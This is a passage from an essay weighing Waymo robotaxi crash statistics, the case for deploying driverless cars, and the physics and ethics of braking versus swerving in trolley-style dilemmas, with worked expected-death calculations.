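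With so few deaths, the comparison with human drivers depends on how one counts them. After 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes, though they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that this was a worse record than that of average Americans, who drive about 80 million miles per death. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* objects that he compared Waymo's miles per fatal crash with humans' miles per death. Many fatal crashes involve several vehicles, so the average human-driven car is in a fatal crash every 56 million miles, and Waymo's figure of 63.5 million is slightly better. Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles in the crash. This gives Waymo 0.47 deaths, or one per 270 million miles, but one more death in a crash with no other vehicle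 would have changed that to one per 86 million.

The injury figures are much firmer, but they are skewed by the many robotaxis that carry no passengers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes happened with no passenger in the car. Somebody was hurt in 66% of comparable crashes with human drivers, 28% of all driverless crashes, and 44% of driverless crashes with a passenger on board. Empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in severity, but they cannot explain the drop in pedestrian injuries or Waymo's 82% reduction in crashes that set off an airbag, since airbags inflate whether or not anyone is sitting behind them.

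Henry Liu, who directs a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, points out that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. The company's benchmark accounts for this by excluding freeways, so its results don't apply to them. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". According to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), the company linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Koopman adds that a software update could change a car's behaviour overnight, and thinks companies should restart their mileage count after each major update. Companies that did so would rarely have enough miles to prove anything about safety.

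### The duty to deploy

Jonathan Slotkin, an American neurosurgeon, thinks the evidence is already good enough to act on. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026) describes a power cut that darkened traffic lights across a third of San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic while they waited for remote staff to respond. No car crashed and nobody was hurt, yet the story made the news when the deaths of about 115 Americans in crashes with human drivers on an average day did not. Slotkin blames this double standard for slowing the adoption of cars that would save lives, and traces it partly to nearly every driver's belief that they are better than average. The head of GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices, makes the same complaint in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*.

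Slotkin also compares the cars to a new drug. In a passage that appears in eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*, he notes that researchers stop a trial early when a treatment works so well that it would be "unethical to continue giving anyone a placebo". The analogy is imperfect because drug researchers assign patients at random and outsiders usually review the results before anyone stops a trial, whereas Waymo chooses its own streets and reports its own mileage. But Slotkin's argument does not depend on the company's best figure, since it would be hard to justify keeping the cars off city streets even if they prevented only the 68% of crashes that Teoh and colleagues found.

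Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard went further in *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017) and argued for a ban on human driving once self-driving cars are safer than people, because a person at the wheel would then be like a drunk driver among sober ones. But a ban would require much more than good cars in five cities. Waymo's total driving so far amounts to less than a ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in a year, so most people would have no way to replace the car they had to give up. The present evidence supports letting Waymo operate and expand on city streets. It gives much less support to forcing people out of their own cars, and none to companies that do not publish their mileage.

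One objection even to the weaker duty is that people who never agreed to take part bear the early risks. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes two cases under federal investigation. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but still hit a schoolgirl who came out quickly from between two queuing cars. She had minor injuries. In Austin, a car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past.

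These children consented to neither robotaxis nor human drivers, and if pedestrian injuries fall by 93%, the risk to almost every child goes down. The objection would be much stronger if the cars made a particular group less safe. Children getting off school buses might be such a group, since the Austin school district has reported several similar incidents, and an average over all pedestrians could hide the added risk to them. A regulator who accepts the duty to deploy can still insist that the company fix this problem before expanding.

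A second objection is that we should wait until we know more. Waymo answers with a modelling study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying slightly safer cars early prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. But a bad early crash can delay the later benefits. Teoh and colleagues recall that two such crashes shut down whole programmes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a car from Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. So the case for early deployment holds only for cars that are clearly safer, which has to be shown for each company.

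Cheaper and more pleasant trips may also lead people to travel more by car. At 18% of the human rate of injury crashes, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injuries went up. (Waymo puts the threshold at an 80% increase in driving, which is lower than its own crash rate implies.) This comparison doesn't apply to passengers who would otherwise have taken a bus or train, which are already safer than cars.

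Finally, Zipper doubts that self-driving cars are the best way to prevent deaths. His alternatives include devices that stop drivers from speeding, limits on the size of cars, protected cycle lanes, roundabouts and better public transport. The Argument replies that a city can build cycle lanes and allow robotaxis too, and that robotaxis cost the taxpayer nothing. That is a good answer to anyone who wants to ban the cars until the streets are better, but it does not show that a government should spend money on them. By Waymo's figures, automatic emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes, so putting it in every car would prevent about an eighth of the total. Robotaxis that prevented 82% of crashes would have to take over roughly 15% of all driving to prevent as many.

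### Braking and swerving

None of these statistics concerns a choice between victims. Crash reports describe what a car hit, but seldom what it could have hit instead. In many of the remaining crashes, the driverless car probably had no such choice, because another vehicle hit it from behind. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions, and Jang found that in serious rear-end collisions, the driverless car was about eight times as likely to be the one in front.

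When a car has other options, there is still a strong physical reason for it to brake in a straight line. Tyres can exert only a limited force on the road before they slide, and braking and steering both use that force. A car that swerves must therefore brake less hard or it will skid. For this reason, Davnall (2019) argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that a self-driving car should always make an emergency stop in a dilemma that involves no other vehicle.

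Suppose a car's tyres can slow or turn it by at most 8 metres per second per second. Braking and steering act at right angles and share that limit, so if steering uses 6, only √(8² − 6²), or about 5.3, is left for braking. The car is travelling at 50 km/h, and five pedestrians are 10 metres ahead. If it brakes in a straight line, it hits them at about 21 km/h. If it swerves while braking, it moves about two metres sideways over the same distance and is still travelling at about 34 km/h. According to a study that Davnall quotes, a pedestrian's risk of death is more than five times as high at 50 km/h as at 30. At that rate, the extra 13 km/h roughly triples the risk of death for anyone the car hits on the pavement.

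A swerving car may also spin and hit something side-on, which is more dangerous for the people inside. At 30 mph, the driver's risk of death is 3% in a frontal impact and 25% in a side impact. Davnall adds that the car cannot have enough information to justify these risks. Its sensors view a crowd from the side, so two visible people on the pavement may be hiding two more. Children who have run into the road may jump back onto the pavement just as the car steers towards it, and somebody may step out of a shop.

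These are all reasons for thinking that swerving puts more lives at risk. A car that followed the minimising rule and had accurate estimates would take them into account, and so would usually brake too. Davnall's argument therefore does not refute the rule. If she is right, the rule and a simple instruction to brake in lane would nearly always produce the same behaviour, and choosing the simple instruction would lead to few extra deaths or none. Her conclusion does not extend to every crash with other vehicles, because stopping does little to protect anyone when a lorry is heading straight for the car.

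### The break-even point

In version B, the deaths from staying on course and from swerving are both certain. Suppose instead that staying on course kills all five with probability *p* and otherwise kills nobody, while swerving still certainly kills the bystander. The expected deaths are 5*p* for staying and 1 for swerving, so swerving is better only if *p* is above 0.2.

Swerving may also fail to save the five, because the car skids into them or they move the wrong way. If it fails half the time, the expected deaths from swerving are 1 + 2.5*p*, and swerving is better only if *p* is above 0.4. In general, if swerving spares the five with probability *s*, then *p* must be above 1/(5*s*). If *s* is 0.2 or less, the car should brake even if braking is sure to kill all five.

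A bystander hit by a car at 34 km/h is quite likely to survive, so the rule has to compare her risk with that of the people in the road. In the braking example, her risk is about three times that of each pedestrian. Swerving therefore reduces expected deaths if it spares the five more than about 60% of the time (3/5). With only two people in the road, swerving would increase expected deaths even if it always spared them. Davnall's "always" is therefore too strong arithmetically, but a car would need fairly reliable information about its tyres, the road surface and six people's movements before swerving made sense.

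Version A gives a different result because the occupant has a seat belt, an airbag and a bonnet that crumples. If hitting the wall head-on had a 3% chance of killing her, and the car would certainly miss the pedestrians, swerving would be better whenever *p* is above 0.006. Even at the 25% risk of a side impact, swerving would be better whenever *p* is above 0.05. The physical case for braking is therefore much weaker when the alternative is hitting a wall than when it is hitting a person, and the minimising rule would put the occupant at risk more often than a bystander. The occupant would also be far less likely to die than the philosophers' example suggests, which makes it harder to defend a rule that protects her whatever the risk to the pedestrians.

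### Learning to decide

A self-driving car chooses a small change of speed or direction many times a second, using incomplete information about where everything is, rather than deciding once between two known outcomes. In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) says she thinks such cars will most likely use a mathematical model called a partially observable Markov decision process. Under this model, the car estimates how likely each possible state of the world is and revises its estimates when new sensor readings arrive. It picks the action with the highest expected reward, counting later rewards as well as immediate ones. In the version Roff discusses, the car learns from experience which actions lead to reward.

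Roff sees two obstacles to teaching such a system how to handle a trade-off between harms. The first is that the system would need practice. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon let a small drone crash 11,500 times so that it could learn to fly, but nobody can let cars repeatedly hit pedestrians to learn how to choose between them. The second is that engineers must specify the right answer before the system can learn it, and people have not agreed on one.

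Simulation overcomes much of the first obstacle, although a simulated car learns only as much about skidding and frightened pedestrians as its programmers knew. The second obstacle counts less against the minimising rule than Roff suggests, because "fewest expected deaths" is a definite target stated in probabilities, which the system already works with. *The Ethical Decision Head* describes a driving component trained to minimise casualties. Its 200 test scenarios show that engineers can give a system this aim, but they cannot show that the system would predict deaths correctly on a wet street at 50 km/h.

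Some engineers think the problem is imaginary. David Twohig, a former Waymo manager, says in Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) that journalists and philosophers discuss such dilemmas but engineers do not. He says engineers design the car never to react too late, so that it never faces one. Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which develops driverless lorries, also rejects the dilemma as unrealistic.

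A car that slows down near parked vehicles and keeps its distance will meet fewer emergencies. But the car in Santa Monica was going only 17 miles per hour and braked, and it still hit the girl. As far as anyone knows, that crash involved no trade-off between her safety and anyone else's, but it shows that good design does not prevent every collision. With enough cars on the road, some of those collisions will happen when the car could have hit someone else instead. Twohig's claim is plausible if it means that such cases are very rare.

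### Risk on every trip

Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, thinks people are wrong to dismiss the dilemmas because they are rare. He told Prospect that a car's position in its lane, and how aggressively it overtakes, can shift risk between cyclists, passengers and pedestrians. Programmers have to choose settings for these behaviors, which in human drivers depend on temperament.

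Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist (the figures are invented). If it keeps to the middle of its lane, the cyclist has a four in a billion chance of dying and the passenger a one in a billion chance. If it moves half a metre towards the oncoming traffic, the cyclist's chance falls to one in a billion and the passenger's rises to two in a billion. Over a billion overtakings, the first position would kill five people and the second would kill three. The minimising rule requires the second position and an occupant-protective rule requires the first, although no single overtaking resembles a trolley case.

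Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, think, however, that in normal driving a car can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once, for example by slowing down when it passes a cyclist. In their view, claims conflict only in abnormal situations such as an unavoidable collision. This is true if each person is entitled only to a risk below some acceptable limit, but if each is entitled to the lowest risk the car could give them, the passenger and the cyclist would want different settings, and their claims would conflict in normal driving too.

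Even fewer people would die if the car waited behind the cyclist until the road was clear. A car programmed only to minimise deaths would therefore always wait, and would drive everywhere at walking pace. Hardly anyone who wants cars to follow the minimising rule in a crash wants that, so a rule for everyday driving must also set how much delay to accept for a small reduction in risk. Companies already have to make this trade-off. eWeek reports that Waymo's cars, once known for overly polite driving, now drive more assertively in San Francisco. They may be giving up some caution for speed.

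Nevertheless, the argument from ability is most convincing in everyday driving. A company can learn fairly reliably which of two overtaking distances is safer by trying both over millions of trips and comparing how often each leads to a near miss. It cannot run a similar test to find out what would have happened if a car had swerved in a particular crash. Using the safer distance also doesn't require steering into anyone, so the objection on behalf of the bystander in version B hardly applies. The software from Munich that spreads risk among road users works on this kind of problem.

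### Whether designers must develop the ability

If a car cannot choose well between victims, its designer has no duty to make it do so today. But she may have a duty to develop that ability, because the lives it could save are a reason to acquire it as well as to use it. The strength of that reason depends on how many lives are at stake.

Waymo's record gives a rough upper limit on the good that choosing between victims could do. Over 271 million miles, its cars avoided about 55 serious crashes that human drivers would have had, and were involved in about three. A perfect ability to choose between victims could have improved only those three, and only if each had involved a harm trade-off. If one in ten of the remaining serious crashes involves such a trade-off, which seems generous, engineers would do at least as much good by preventing a tenth of all remaining serious crashes. That would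 also help people in crashes with only one possible victim, without requiring anyone's death.

The new software would also kill some people by mistake, and those deaths count against its benefit. A car that can swerve into a bystander will sometimes do so when it could have stopped, or when the five people ahead are a reflection in a shop window. Suppose that a real version B, with certain deaths on either side, happens once in 500 million miles. Each correct swerve saves a net four lives, and each mistaken one kills somebody who would have lived. The software would then have to make fewer than four such mistakes in 500 million miles, or one in 125 million, to save more lives than it takes. To show this with 95% confidence on the road, a company would need about 375 million miles without a mistake, which is more than Waymo has driven. If the dilemma were ten times rarer, the company would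 need ten times as many miles. Simulation could supply some of the evidence, but only for mistakes that somebody had thought to simulate.

On these figures, a designer who leaves out the ability to compare casualties and spends the money on better brakes and sensors is not neglecting anyone's life. But the figures could change. To avoid crashes, a car has to predict where people will move and how quickly it can stop, and improving those predictions also makes it better at comparing casualties. Designers may therefore develop much of this ability without intending to.
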